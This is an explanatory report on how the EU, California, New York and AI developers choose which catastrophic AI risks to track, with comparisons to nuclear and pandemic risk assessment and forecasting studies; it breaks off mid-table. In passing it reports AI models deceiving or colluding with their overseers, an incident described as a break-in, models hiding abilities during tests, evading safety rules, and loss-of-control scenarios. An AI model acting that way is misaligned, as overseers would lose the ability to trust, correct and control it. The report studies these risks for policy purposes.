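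Some decisions don't require an accurate total. In the three-step example, a measure that halves the chance of one step halves the risk, whether a successful attack costs $1 million or $100 million. Jackson and colleagues suggest building several models with different assumptions and checking whether they rank the possible safeguards in the same order, even if their totals differ.

Deciding whether an AI model is safe enough to release is harder, because that depends on the total risk. If the inputs are sound, a handful of scenarios can show that the total is above an agreed limit, but not that it is below, because the scenarios nobody modelled might add enough risk to exceed the limit.

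## How companies and regulators choose which risks to track

Developers can't investigate every scenario on a long list before releasing a model, so companies and lawmakers choose a few risks that developers must always assess. The European Union's code of practice sets out a procedure for choosing them, while California and New York define the risks in law. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each list their own in a voluntary safety policy. At least nine other companies have such policies, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

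### How the EU Code builds its list

The EU AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce "systemic risks" from the most capable general-purpose models, but is vague about how. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission released in July 2025, supplies the details. Signing is voluntary, but regulators will presume that a company that follows the Code is complying with the Act (CSET, 2025). OpenAI, Google, Mistral and Anthropic voiced support for the Code, while Meta refused to sign.

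The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part of the Code that deals with systemic risk. A company starts by listing the risks its model might pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Code's examples include major accidents, concentration of power, and harm to mental health, democracy, the environment and animals.

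The company has to consult three kinds of information to compile this list. The first is general research, for which the Code suggests literature reviews, incident databases, forecasts, and interviews with experts or the public. The second is what the company knows about this model and similar ones, including serious incidents and near misses. The third is relevant information from the EU's AI Office, its scientific panel, and other bodies that the Office endorses.

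Next, the company decides which of the listed risks are systemic. The Code gives three essential characteristics, all based on the Act:

- the risk is specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models;
- it has a significant impact on the EU market;
- the impact can spread at scale through the businesses and people who use the model.

A risk is also more likely to count if it grows with the model's capabilities or its number of users, develops quickly, triggers other risks, is hard to reverse, or lets a few people or events do disproportionate harm. The company also considers where the risk comes from. The Code lists 37 possible sources, including 14 capabilities, such as long-term planning, and 10 propensities, such as a tendency to collude with other models. The rest concern the model's surroundings, such as its access to tools.

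Whatever the company concludes, it must include four risks:

- **CBRN:** the model makes an attack or accident with such weapons easier or more damaging.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables sophisticated, large-scale cyberattacks.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model helps someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

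The company then writes scenarios showing how each risk on its final list could lead to harm. The scenarios must be "appropriate" in number and level of detail, but the Code does not define the term. The company uses them to model each risk and estimate its probability and severity. It must also define measurable capability tiers for each of the four mandatory risks, including at least one the model has not reached. For any other risk, it may use different criteria if capability tiers are unsuitable.

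This process leaves companies a lot of discretion. For example, one company could argue that concentration of power belongs on the final list because the risk grows with AI's capabilities, is hard to reverse and lets a few people do enormous harm. Another could argue that it doesn't belong there because the danger comes from how governments and owners use AI in general and isn't specific to the most advanced models. Either position seems defensible under the Code.

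The Commission gained the power to enforce these obligations on 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the EU market, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models*. The Commission will probably find it easier to show that a company assessed a mandatory risk badly than that it wrongly left another risk off its list.

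New risks pose a further problem. In a 2025 statement that the Future of Life Institute published with the text, the chairs who led the drafting warned that nobody at the AI Office was assigned to watch developments at the frontier. They wanted a dedicated unit for this.

### What California and New York require

California's SB 53 doesn't require a comparable search for risks. It requires large developers to publish a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risk, which it limits to three categories: CBRN weapons; cyberattacks and serious crimes that an AI commits without meaningful human oversight; and AI that evades control. Manipulation is not on the list. The law's category for cyberattacks is also narrower than the EU Code's. It apparently excludes attacks in which a criminal directs an AI model through every step, which the EU's category covers.

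New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California (The Paypers, 2026, *New York RAISE Act*). The version that legislators passed in June 2025 covered mass harm caused by either CBRN weapons or AI systems that act without meaningful human intervention in ways that would be crimes if a person did them. The governor signed the bill that December after agreeing with legislators on amendments to bring it closer to California's law. A company whose list of tracked risks satisfies California will therefore probably have little to add for New York.

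### OpenAI's five criteria

Of the three companies, OpenAI is the most explicit about how it chooses which risks to track. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a capability becomes a "Tracked Category" if the risk it creates meets five criteria. OpenAI then tests for that capability before major releases and prepares safeguards for models that reach a set level.

The table applies the criteria to biological weapons, which OpenAI tracks, and persuasion, which it stopped tracking in April 2025. OpenAI has not published its judgment on each criterion, so the entries are a reconstruction.

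| Criterion | What it requires | Biological weapons | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | An identifiable path from the capability to severe harm | Pass: a model could help a novice make a known agent | Unclear: the path from changed opinions to mass harm is long |
| Measurable | Tests that closely track the potential for harm | Pass: experts can test a model's knowledge and troubleshooting | Unclear: experiments can measure changed opinions but not the eventual harm |
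| Severe | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Pass | Probably fail: damage to democracy doesn't count in itself |
| Net new | Not possible in the same way, or at the same scale or cost, with the tools of 2021 | Pass: novices lacked this help | Unclear: propaganda is old, but AI makes it cheaper and more personal |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Harm that people feel at once or cannot undo | Pass | Probably fail: opinions usually change slowly, and opponents can respond |

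OpenAI said that persuasion risks did not meet its criteria and that many of them needed solutions "at a systemic or societal level". It still banned the use of its products for political manipulation and investigated misuse. Fortune (2025) reported that safety experts disagreed about the new version of the framework, with some praising its clearer categories.

The framework also has a second list, "Research Categories", for capabilities that could contribute to severe harm but don't yet meet the criteria. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons there because outsiders can't fully study nuclear weapons development without classified information. It did not argue that such weapons were less dangerous. A very severe risk can therefore be left off the main list because it is hard to measure.

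Two other research categories are long-range autonomy, in which a model carries out a long series of actions without human direction, and undermining safeguards, which includes deceiving or colluding with the systems that oversee the model. The Hugging Face break-in involved both kinds of behaviour. The following month, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the framework. Its reasons for a broader approach included the break-in and early evidence that its Astra model might have reached the framework's highest cybersecurity level.

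OpenAI also has a separate list of risks for regulators in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, which explains how the company complies with SB 53 and the EU Code. The list includes all four of the EU's mandatory risks, so manipulation is back on one of OpenAI's lists a year after the company dropped persuasion from the other. The new framework has three tiers for each of the other risks but none for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and prefers monitoring after release to testing before it.

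### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds. The first two concern chemical and biological weapons, one for known weapons and one for new ones. The third concerns misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, where they could carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. The fourth concerns AI that automates research in fields such as energy, robotics and weapons, where rapid progress could threaten international security or upset the global balance of power. For this threshold, Anthropic currently tests only for the automation of AI research, partly because this is easier to assess.

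Anthropic's voluntary policy has no threshold for cyberattacks. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, calls this odd but acknowledges the argument that cyberattacks alone aren't catastrophic enough. That argument fits Anthropic's definition of catastrophic risk, which refers to harms such as existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems. But in a legislative proposal, Anthropic names offensive cyber operations among the risks developers should prioritise. It also deals with SB 53's requirements in separate documents, so the voluntary policy is not a full list of the risks it tracks.

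Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) describes a process more like the EU's. The company considers a wide range of risks, using its own taxonomies, its staff's expertise and outside research, and then selects those that could be severe. It chose CBRN, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and a combined category for misalignment and AI that speeds up AI research. For each, it identifies how a model could cause severe harm and sets a threshold at the minimum capabilities a model would need to do so. The framework's criteria are less specific than OpenAI's, so it is harder for an outsider to check why a risk was included or left out.

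All three companies have changed their categories since the start of 2025.

| Date | Company | Change | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Dropped persuasion | It did not meet the five criteria |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Moved nuclear and radiological weapons to the research list | Full study requires classified information |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Split up "model autonomy" and kept only self-improvement as a tracked category | Self-improvement is a distinct risk, and threat models for the rest were immature |
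| September 2025 | Google DeepMind | Added harmful manipulation | People could misuse models to change beliefs in high-stakes settings |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Replaced CBRN thresholds with chemical and biological ones, and gave misalignment its own threshold | Part of a complete rewrite; the changelog gives no specific reason |
| April 2026 | Google DeepMind | Merged misalignment with automated AI research, and added a lower CBRN threshold | The lower threshold captures harm that is significant but not severe |

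Anthropic had previously covered misalignment under its threshold for automated research. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) said it was getting harder to rule out that a model had crossed that threshold, and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like. A separate category lets the company examine misalignment without first deciding whether a model has crossed the threshold.

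### Which risks are on the lists

The table compares the EU's mandatory risks and California's definition with the three companies' voluntary policies. "Partly" means a list includes only some forms of the risk, or treats it as an example, a research topic or part of another category.

| Risk | EU Code | SB 53 | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
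| Loss of control | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Cyberattacks | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Yes |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Yes |
| Automated AI research | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Harmful manipulation | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Concentration of power | Partly | No | No | Partly | No |
| Conflict between states | No | No | No | Partly | No |
| Gradual disempowerment | No | No | No | No | No |

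Biological and chemical weapons are the only risks that all five lists cover in full. All five also cover loss of control, at least in part. None has a category for concentration of power, conflict between states or gradual disempowerment, although concentration of power was among the risks that most worried the experts in the 2026 Delphi study.

### Why the structural risks are missing

The three missing risks are structural, meaning they arise more from the behaviour of many companies, governments and people than from any single model. Developers have a practical reason to leave them out. A company can test its own model's knowledge of biology, block dangerous requests and delay the release if the blocks fail. It has no comparable test for whether two countries will go to war over AI, and delaying one model would probably not stop them. OpenAI's remark about societal-level solutions is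 a version of this argument.

Anthropic has a similar concern even about risks it does track. It argues that if one careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful companies will set the pace. Since February 2026, its policy has therefore separated what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry.

The criteria also exclude structural risks, however serious. Gradual disempowerment could well be irremediable, and Kulveit and colleagues describe how it could happen. But no test of a single model can measure how much influence people are losing, and OpenAI's definition of severe harm covers only deaths, injuries and economic damage. SB 53 requires the harm to come from a single incident. The EU requires a risk to be specific to the most advanced capabilities, but cheap, ordinary models could also displace workers. In a related criticism, Murray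 and colleagues say that company frameworks set thresholds for what a model can do rather than for the resulting risk.

Both explanations are partly right, but they call for different responses. If developers can do little about structural risks, governments need to track them instead. If the criteria are the obstacle, companies and regulators can change them, as they already have in some cases. Google DeepMind set a threshold for manipulation even though it regards the research as immature. Anthropic will consider its threshold for automated research met if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible cause. This threshold is based on AI's effects rather than a test score. The company says it has been difficult to define, but it revised the definition and kept the category.

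The practical explanation is strongest for conflict between states, which no developer controls. It is weakest for concentration of power, because AI companies could themselves gain that power and can limit what their own leaders do with their models. Anthropic recommends that once AI can automate research, developers should prevent any employee, including the chief executive, from bypassing the rules on internal use. It presents this as an industry goal and doesn't promise to meet it alone. Google DeepMind considers background checks and access restrictions sufficient for now against insiders who might misuse the weapons, cyber or manipulation capabilities it tracks.

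## How nuclear and pandemic risks are assessed, and what carries over to AI

Engineers, defence analysts and epidemiologists were estimating catastrophic risks decades before AI companies began choosing which ones to track. People often recommend their methods for AI, but each field has built its methods around the evidence it has, and the evidence about reactor accidents, nuclear war and natural pandemics differs greatly in kind.

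### Reactor accidents

Early estimates of reactor risk relied on expert opinion. In 1957, Brookhaven National Laboratory calculated that a severe accident could kill 3,400 people. The Atomic Energy Commission, which promoted nuclear power in the United States, put the probability at about one in a million per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year). It based this estimate on a poll of experts, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, and admitted that nobody would ever know the exact figure.

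A team of 60 then spent three years replacing the poll with a calculation, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published as its *Reactor Safety Study* (1975). American reactors of the kind they studied had by then run for about 200 reactor-years without melting any fuel. This was weak evidence that meltdowns were rare, because reactors that averaged one every 1,000 reactor-years would have had an 82% chance of the same record. But equipment failures and human errors were common enough for the team to estimate how often they happened. The team combined these rates in fault trees and event trees to estimate one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years, or a 1-in-200 chance each year of a melt somewhere among the 100 reactors expected by 1980. Analysts now usually quote the core damage frequency, which also includes accidents that badly damage the fuel without melting it.

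The team could not prove that they had thought of every accident, but they had good reason to think they had found the important ones, because a large release of radioactivity is possible only if the fuel melts. They could therefore concentrate on how it could melt. They believed their probabilities were correct to within a factor of five.

Three years later, *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978) disputed the factor of five. It called the method sound but said the uncertainty was "greatly understated". The reviewers found that the original team had too little data, handled common-cause failures badly and made statistical mistakes. Because the team had also made some cautious assumptions, such as giving operators no credit for improvising during an accident, the reviewers couldn't tell whether the total was too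 high or too low. The Electric Power Research Institute replied in *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* that the study had probably overstated the risk, and that if it had understated it, the error was a factor of four at most.

In 1979, two months after the NRC disowned the study's executive summary, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The agency's historian, Thomas Wellock, recounts in NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* that the 1975 team had identified small coolant leaks and operator error as major causes of meltdowns, and both contributed to the accident. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's priorities did not reflect this finding. The study's ranking of causes therefore proved useful even though nobody could vouch for its estimate of total risk.

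### Comparing the estimates with the accident record

Raju (2014), in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, counted eight core-damage accidents at commercial reactors in 15,247 reactor-years, up to the end of 2012. At the rate estimated in 1975, there should have been fewer than one. Raju focused on the much lower rates that companies quote for newer designs. He found that the historical rate was almost certainly higher than these, even if safety had improved exponentially over time.

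Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016) wrote the NRC's response to comparisons of this kind in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking*. They argue that dividing accidents by reactor-years treats all reactors as interchangeable and unchanging. This assumption is roughly true of pumps and valves, they say, but whole plants differ in design, site and operation, and engineers have modified them after past accidents.

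| Basis of the estimate | Core damage or core melt |
|---|---|
| 1975 study | 1 in 20,000 reactor-years |
| Recent studies of 61 US reactors | 1 in 250,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| Company figures for three newer designs | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1.4 million |
| Worldwide accidents, as counted by Raju | 1 in 1,900 |

Siu and colleagues are right that a worldwide average is a poor estimate for one plant today. Raju's eight accidents include Chernobyl and two at French gas-cooled reactors, types the 1975 study did not cover. The United States had had one core-damage accident in about 3,840 reactor-years, and the 1975 rate gave a 17% chance of at least one over that period. But changes that engineers make after an accident are not evidence that earlier estimates were sound, and the worldwide record is the closest thing to an independent test of the method.

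Even the number of accidents is disputed. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015) points out that the International Atomic Energy Agency publishes no historical database of the events it rates. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) gives three to five core-damage events, while one estimate that Siu and colleagues cite uses 11. The total depends heavily on whether the three meltdowns at Fukushima, Japan, which followed a single tsunami in 2011, count as one accident or three.

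Fukushima also shows how badly a calculation can go wrong when it assumes that failures are independent. Raju notes that the site had 13 backup diesel generators. The tsunami disabled 12 of them at once. If each had a 10% chance of failing in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of exactly 12 failing would be about 1 in 100 billion.

### Nuclear war

No two nuclear-armed states have ever fought a nuclear war, so analysts have no base rate (historical frequency) to start from. The United States and the Soviet Union both had nuclear weapons by 1949, and the 77 years since then without such a war are consistent with a wide range of probabilities.

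| If the annual probability of nuclear war were | Chance of 77 years without one |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93% |
| 1% | 46% |
| 5% | 2% |

The record makes 5% look unlikely but barely helps anyone choose between 1% and 0.1%.

In a collection on nuclear risk edited by Scouras, Hellman argues that near misses provide information that years of peace alone do not. He compares each year of peace to a coin landing on tails. If the coin sometimes teetered on its edge first, an observer should be less confident that it is heavily weighted towards tails. He thinks it teetered in 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis. President Kennedy later put the odds of war during that crisis at between one in three and even.

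If a crisis that serious happens once in 77 years, Kennedy's odds imply an annual risk of 0.4–0.6%, assuming the war would have been nuclear. Someone who thinks deterrence worked as intended, because both leaders stepped back once they understood the danger, might put the chance of war at 1 in 100. The annual risk would then be 0.013%. The crisis happened only once, so nobody can measure how often such crises end in war.

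Bennett, in the same collection, observes that studying near misses has worked well in aviation and anaesthesia, where incidents are frequent and easy to identify, and deliberate harm is rare or mostly preventable. The use of nuclear weapons is perhaps the hardest case for this method, because it is rare and intentional.

*Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023), written by a National Academies committee at the direction of Congress, reviews the available methods but does not try to estimate the risk. It describes seven routes to nuclear war: preventive, preemptive, escalatory, catalytic (a third party draws others in), accidental, unauthorised and misinformed. The routes overlap, and the committee did not consider the list complete.

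The committee also emphasised that adversaries adapt. Engineers can test how often a country's missile defences hit a target, but the defences may lead a rival to build more missiles or consider striking first. Game theory can represent these choices only if the analyst knows what each side wants and what it believes about the other, both of which governments try to hide.

Estimates of the consequences are better supported, at least for immediate deaths and injuries, because analysts can use physics and data from nuclear tests. Fires in modern cities and effects on the climate are much harder to predict, according to the committee. Famine estimates are also uncertain because they depend on how far smoke from the fires would cool the climate and reduce harvests.

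The committee doubted that an estimate of the overall risk would help policymakers much, given the uncertainty. It saw more value in narrower questions, such as whether a detector at a border crossing would register a given level of radiation. An engineer can answer that by testing the detector.

### Natural pandemics

Epidemics have a far longer record. Marani and colleagues (2021) used centuries of that record to build a frequency-severity curve, which shows how often epidemics of at least a given size occur. Kaplan and Garrick's risk curve has the same form, but its probabilities come from imagined scenarios instead of past events.

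A few well-known pandemics are enough for a rough estimate of annual risk. Since 1900, respiratory viruses have caused four pandemics that killed at least a million people each, in 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2020. Two of them, the 1918 influenza and COVID-19, each killed at least 10 million. Over 126 years, that is about 3.2% a year for pandemics that kill at least a million people and 1.6% for those that kill at least 10 million.

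To find the chance of living through at least one of the larger kind in an 80-year life, an analyst calculates the chance of avoiding them every year and subtracts it from 1:

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − 0.016)⁸⁰ ≈ 72%

The 72% estimate is very uncertain, because two events in 126 years could easily come from a true annual rate anywhere between 0.3% and 5%, which would put the lifetime probability between 20% and 98%. The estimate also assumes a constant rate, although travel, farming and medicine all change it.

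The frequency of the largest pandemics is even harder to estimate, because four events are far too few to extrapolate from. In this sample, raising the threshold tenfold halves the frequency. If that pattern continued, a pandemic that killed a billion people would happen about every 250 years. To make better-supported estimates, researchers look for longer records and use extreme value theory, a branch of statistics for rare, very large events. *Using Extreme Value Theory Approaches to Forecast the Probability of Outbreak* applies the theory to influenza in one Chinese province and describes its extrapolations beyond the observed data as reliable. They can be reliable only if the same processes produce both ordinary and extreme outbreaks.

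Older records are also less precise. *Trends of infectious diseases, epidemic patterns, and the association with meteorological events* covers 2,500 years, but grades its 1,776 records on a three-level scale of consequences, which is much coarser than a death toll.

The record of natural epidemics doesn't cover engineered pathogens. The number of attacks depends on how many people have both the motive and the means, which can change within a few years. Severity depends partly on the attackers' choices, so past natural epidemics don't set an upper limit on it. Forecasts of human-caused epidemics, including those by the Forecasting Research Institute, therefore rely heavily on expert judgement.

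### How AI compares

| | Reactor accidents | Nuclear war | Natural pandemics | AI catastrophes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historical frequency | A few accidents in over 15,000 reactor-years | No exchange between nuclear-armed states | Centuries of epidemics | None so far, though there are smaller incidents |
| Known mechanism of harm | Yes | Yes for immediate effects, less so for climate | Yes | For some kinds of misuse; disputed for loss of control |
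| Component data | Good | Some, such as tests of detectors | Some, such as how fast a known disease spreads | Test results that may not apply to the next model |
| Adaptive actors | Few, except in sabotage | Central | Nobody plans the outbreak, though pathogens evolve | Attackers, rival companies and possibly the AI itself |
| Stability over time | Changes over years or decades | Can change within days in a crisis | Mostly gradual change | Can change with each new model |

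AI risk most resembles the risk of nuclear war in its historical frequency and adaptive actors. Its mechanisms are less well understood than those of any of the other three risks. The 1975 reactor safety team could search for ways to melt fuel because every large release had to involve melted fuel, but nobody has found a step that all AI catastrophes must pass through. RAND's four requirements for extinction are an attempt to identify something similar, but they cover only extinction.

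A company can collect component data on an AI model by running it thousands of times and counting its mistakes. But the count may not predict how often the model will fail in use, because a model, unlike a pump, may behave differently when engineers are testing it. Touzet and colleagues warn that risk estimates could become less useful if models routinely hide their abilities in tests.

A historical rate is useful only while the hazard stays roughly the same. The frequency of nuclear accidents fell substantially after Chernobyl and then remained fairly constant, according to Scientists for Global Responsibility's *Statistically assessing of the risks of commercial nuclear energy*, so older data can mislead even for a mature technology. AI may also change the other hazards in the table. It alters the speed, scale and interaction of existing nuclear and biological risks, according to the Federation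 of American Scientists' *AI Didn't Invent Existential Risk* (2026). Published rankings that place AI beside nuclear war and pandemics therefore compare estimates with very different foundations, for risks that aren't fully separate.

### Which methods transfer

Of the methods used to assess nuclear and pandemic risks, mapping accident sequences carries over best to AI. Lewis and colleagues advised the NRC to keep using fault trees and event trees where data were poor, but to state the limits of its knowledge and not feel obliged to give numbers more precise than rough bounds. This approach suits AI well because an analyst can discover that two safeguards depend on the same log without knowing how often the log fails.

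The practice of comparing two versions of a system also carries over to AI. The NRC often considers how much a modification would change a reactor's core damage frequency, and treats an increase of one in a million per reactor-year as small. Siu and colleagues explain that the change is less sensitive to many uncertainties than the total, because the estimates before and after the modification share the same assumptions. An AI company could compare an agent's risk before and after giving it access to the internet. The comparison would be less reliable if the company replaced the agent's model with a more capable one, because it would be changing the part it understands least.

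Near misses can also inform risk estimates, if companies record them. In *Expert Opinion and Statistical Evidence*, Apostolakis and Mosleh (1979) estimated the core-melt rate from operating experience, including near misses, then updated it with the Reactor Safety Study's figure. They treated that figure as one expert's opinion and modelled the expert's credibility, taking the views of the study's critics into account. AI researchers could treat their own risk models the same way, but they have so little experience to combine with a model that, for now, the result would depend mostly on how much they trusted the model.

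Methods for studying adversaries, such as game theory, are useful for assessing AI misuse because attackers choose targets and respond to defences much as rival states do. These methods are harder to apply to loss of control. Game theory requires assumptions about what each player wants, and one of the main disputes about advanced AI is what such a system would want.

Frequency-severity curves do not transfer to AI catastrophes. An insurer could probably build one for losses from AI-assisted fraud, which happens often, but extending it to an AI takeover would assume that a takeover is an extreme case of fraud. Pooled failure rates do not transfer well either, except for conventional parts of the system such as servers and network equipment.

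Reactor analysts could also replace a poll about the total risk with measurements of its parts, an advantage AI researchers mostly lack. Cyber risk models such as SaferAI's also divide the total into parts, but many of the numbers for those parts still come from experts. Expert estimates can be too high or too low. In early reactor studies, according to Siu and colleagues, experts estimated that the events that start accidents were more frequent than later statistics indicated.

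### Fixed requirements and probabilities in five industries

Regulators can decide whether a system is safe enough by estimating probabilities, or by setting fixed requirements that it must meet however unlikely the problem is. Touzet and colleagues at SaferAI compared five industries and found that all of them combine the two approaches.

| Industry | Fixed element | Probabilistic element |
|---|---|---|
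| Nuclear power | The plant must survive a list of severe accidents, such as a major pipe break | Frequency of core damage, radioactive releases and harm to the public |
| Aviation | An aircraft must still climb if an engine fails at the worst moment of take-off | Ratings of how likely and how severe each hazard is |
| Cybersecurity | Severity scores for known flaws, largely ignoring how likely an attack is | Simulations of expected financial losses |
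| Finance | Banks must withstand a specified crisis, such as a severe recession | The loss that a portfolio should not exceed on, say, 95% of days |
| US Navy submarines | Verified evidence that the hull is watertight and the submarine can recover from flooding | Used selectively, for example for fires in new types of battery |

Fields vary widely in how much they rely on probabilities. Finance relies mainly on them, while the Navy doesn't accept them as evidence for certifying a submarine because nobody can verify them. Cybersecurity is the weakest example, since a severity score only helps people decide what to fix and doesn't guarantee that a system can withstand an attack.

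Touzet and colleagues want a similar combination for AI, with fixed requirements for the most severe risks. They give three reasons why today's models make this difficult. First, regulators would need a list of accidents that the system must survive, but a general-purpose model has too many uses, and gains new abilities too unpredictably, for anyone to write a stable list. Second, a model may find a way around a safety rule, so even a well-defined limit may not hold. Third, nobody can safely stage a real loss of control to test a model, and it is unclear which test behaviour would predict a loss of control.

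All three problems are worse because developers have no blueprint of a model's internal logic. Touzet and colleagues therefore call for research into provably safe AI systems and into methods for understanding existing models.

They also argue that the probability of some AI harms "must be zero", but none of the five industries achieves that. The Navy's stated goal is "maximum reasonable assurance". Meeting a fixed requirement shows only that a system can handle a particular problem under stated conditions, so a nuclear plant that passes its fixed tests can still face an accident that nobody put on the list.

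Regulators can already set requirements of that more modest kind for some of the equipment around a model. For example, a regulator could insist that computers used for dangerous tests have no physical connection to outside networks. An inspector can check for cables and wireless equipment without understanding the model. But the rule would be useless for a product that needs internet access to function.

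## Studies that place AI beside nuclear war and pandemics

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence Statement on AI Risk. The signatories, who included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They gave no estimate for any of the three risks, so someone who put the chance of extinction from AI at 0.1% could sign as readily as someone who put it at 50%. The comparison was also uneven, because the statement referred to extinction only for AI and described the other two as "societal-scale risks".

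The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament produced the fullest set of estimates comparing AI, nuclear war and pandemics, and a prominent later study used the tournament's odds of extinction.

### How the 2022 tournament worked

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament from June to October 2022. Anderson (2026) counts 89 superforecasters and 80 experts among the participants in *Is The World Ending?*. They first made forecasts alone, then worked in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, then worked in mixed teams, and finally saw another team's arguments.

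The organisers could not wait until 2100 to award prizes for accuracy, so they used "reciprocal scoring" for every question beyond 2030. Participants gave their own forecasts and predicted those of the other experts and superforecasters, and the people whose predictions were closest scored best. The organisers also gave prizes for well-argued explanations.

Reciprocal scoring rewards people for knowing what others think, which is useful only if those people also know more about the world. Some evidence suggests that they do on short-range questions. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports that people with high scores tended to give lower estimates of risk. The five AI experts who scored best put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 3%, compared with 12% for AI experts as a whole. But superforecasters outscored experts only because they were better at predicting other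 superforecasters. Superforecasters are a small community who have discussed forecasts with one another for years, so their higher scores may be weak evidence of good judgement about AI.

### What the two groups predicted

The table gives the superforecasters' median estimates. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of at least a tenth of humanity, and counted any fall in the population to below 5,000 as extinction. The last column divides the second figure by the first.

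| Cause | Catastrophe by 2100 | Extinction by 2100 | Extinction as a share of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% | 2% |
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.0018% | 0.2% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Any cause | 9.05% | 1% | 11% |

The superforecasters ranked nuclear weapons first for catastrophe but AI first for extinction, with a probability five times that of nuclear weapons. They seem to have thought that a nuclear war would almost always leave survivors, but that nearly one in five AI catastrophes would not. These shares are rough because they combine medians from separate questions. Whether AI is more dangerous than nuclear war therefore depends on whether the threshold is catastrophe or extinction.

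The AI experts gave much higher figures for AI, 12% for catastrophe and 3% for extinction. Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that experts and superforecasters were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war, measured in percentage points. Measured as ratios, their estimates of extinction differed almost as much for nuclear war as for AI. A commenter on the announcement quotes the experts' estimate of extinction from nuclear war as 0.55%, about seven times the superforecasters' figure. For extinction from AI, the experts' figure was about eight times the superforecasters'. The nuclear gap is small in percentage points only because both estimates are small.

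The figures for pathogens are weaker than the rest. The institute's funders worried that a public discussion of engineered pathogens could spread dangerous information, so the organisers left those questions out of the main tournament and asked them in a survey afterwards. Participants answered once, without debating them in teams. The table's figures for AI and pandemics therefore come from two different procedures, which affects any comparison between them.

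The philosopher Toby Ord had ranked the same hazards two years earlier in his book *The Precipice*. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2120 at 10% from AI, 3.3% from engineered pandemics and 0.1% from nuclear war. His definition of existential catastrophe includes more than extinction, so his figures aren't directly comparable with the tournament's. Ord and the superforecasters both ranked AI first, but Ord considered engineered pandemics 33 times as likely as nuclear war to cause an existential catastrophe, while the superforecasters thought nuclear war was about seven times as likely as engineered pathogens to cause extinction.

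### Why the groups stayed apart

The teams argued mainly about whether sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in time and whether it would have a plausible way to kill so many people. Sceptics pointed out that millions of people live in remote places and that an AI would gain little from using resources to hunt them down. They also expected people to defend themselves, perhaps with the help of other AI systems. Those who were more worried replied that an AI would have many possible methods, including biological and nuclear weapons, and might need to succeed only once. The argument about remote places is a good reason to doubt extinction but not catastrophe, because an AI could kill a tenth of humanity in cities alone.

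In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that four months of discussion didn't materially change either side's views. The format may partly explain this. One participant recalled that feedback often took more than a week to arrive, by which time he had forgotten the details of his forecast, and another wished for calls instead of comment threads. But the institute's later adversarial collaboration didn't bring the two sides together either, so better conversations would probably not have resolved the disagreement.

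The experts may also have been unusually worried. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and many members of that movement consider AI a leading threat to humanity. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's later report, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, found that accuracy on the short-run questions was unrelated to beliefs about existential risk, so the results so far don't show which group to trust.

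Participants who gave high estimates for AI risk also tended to give high ones for nuclear and biological risks. This suggests that participants disagree partly about how dangerous the world is in general. If so, a participant's ranking of the hazards may be more informative than any single estimate.

### If advanced AI arrives

Forecasting closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Many people's expectations about AI have changed since then, so it matters how the participants' estimates depended on the speed of progress. A survey after the tournament asked them to suppose that AI that could fully replace human labour had arrived by 2070.

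| | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | Extinction by 2100, if such AI arrives by 2070 | Extinction from any cause by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
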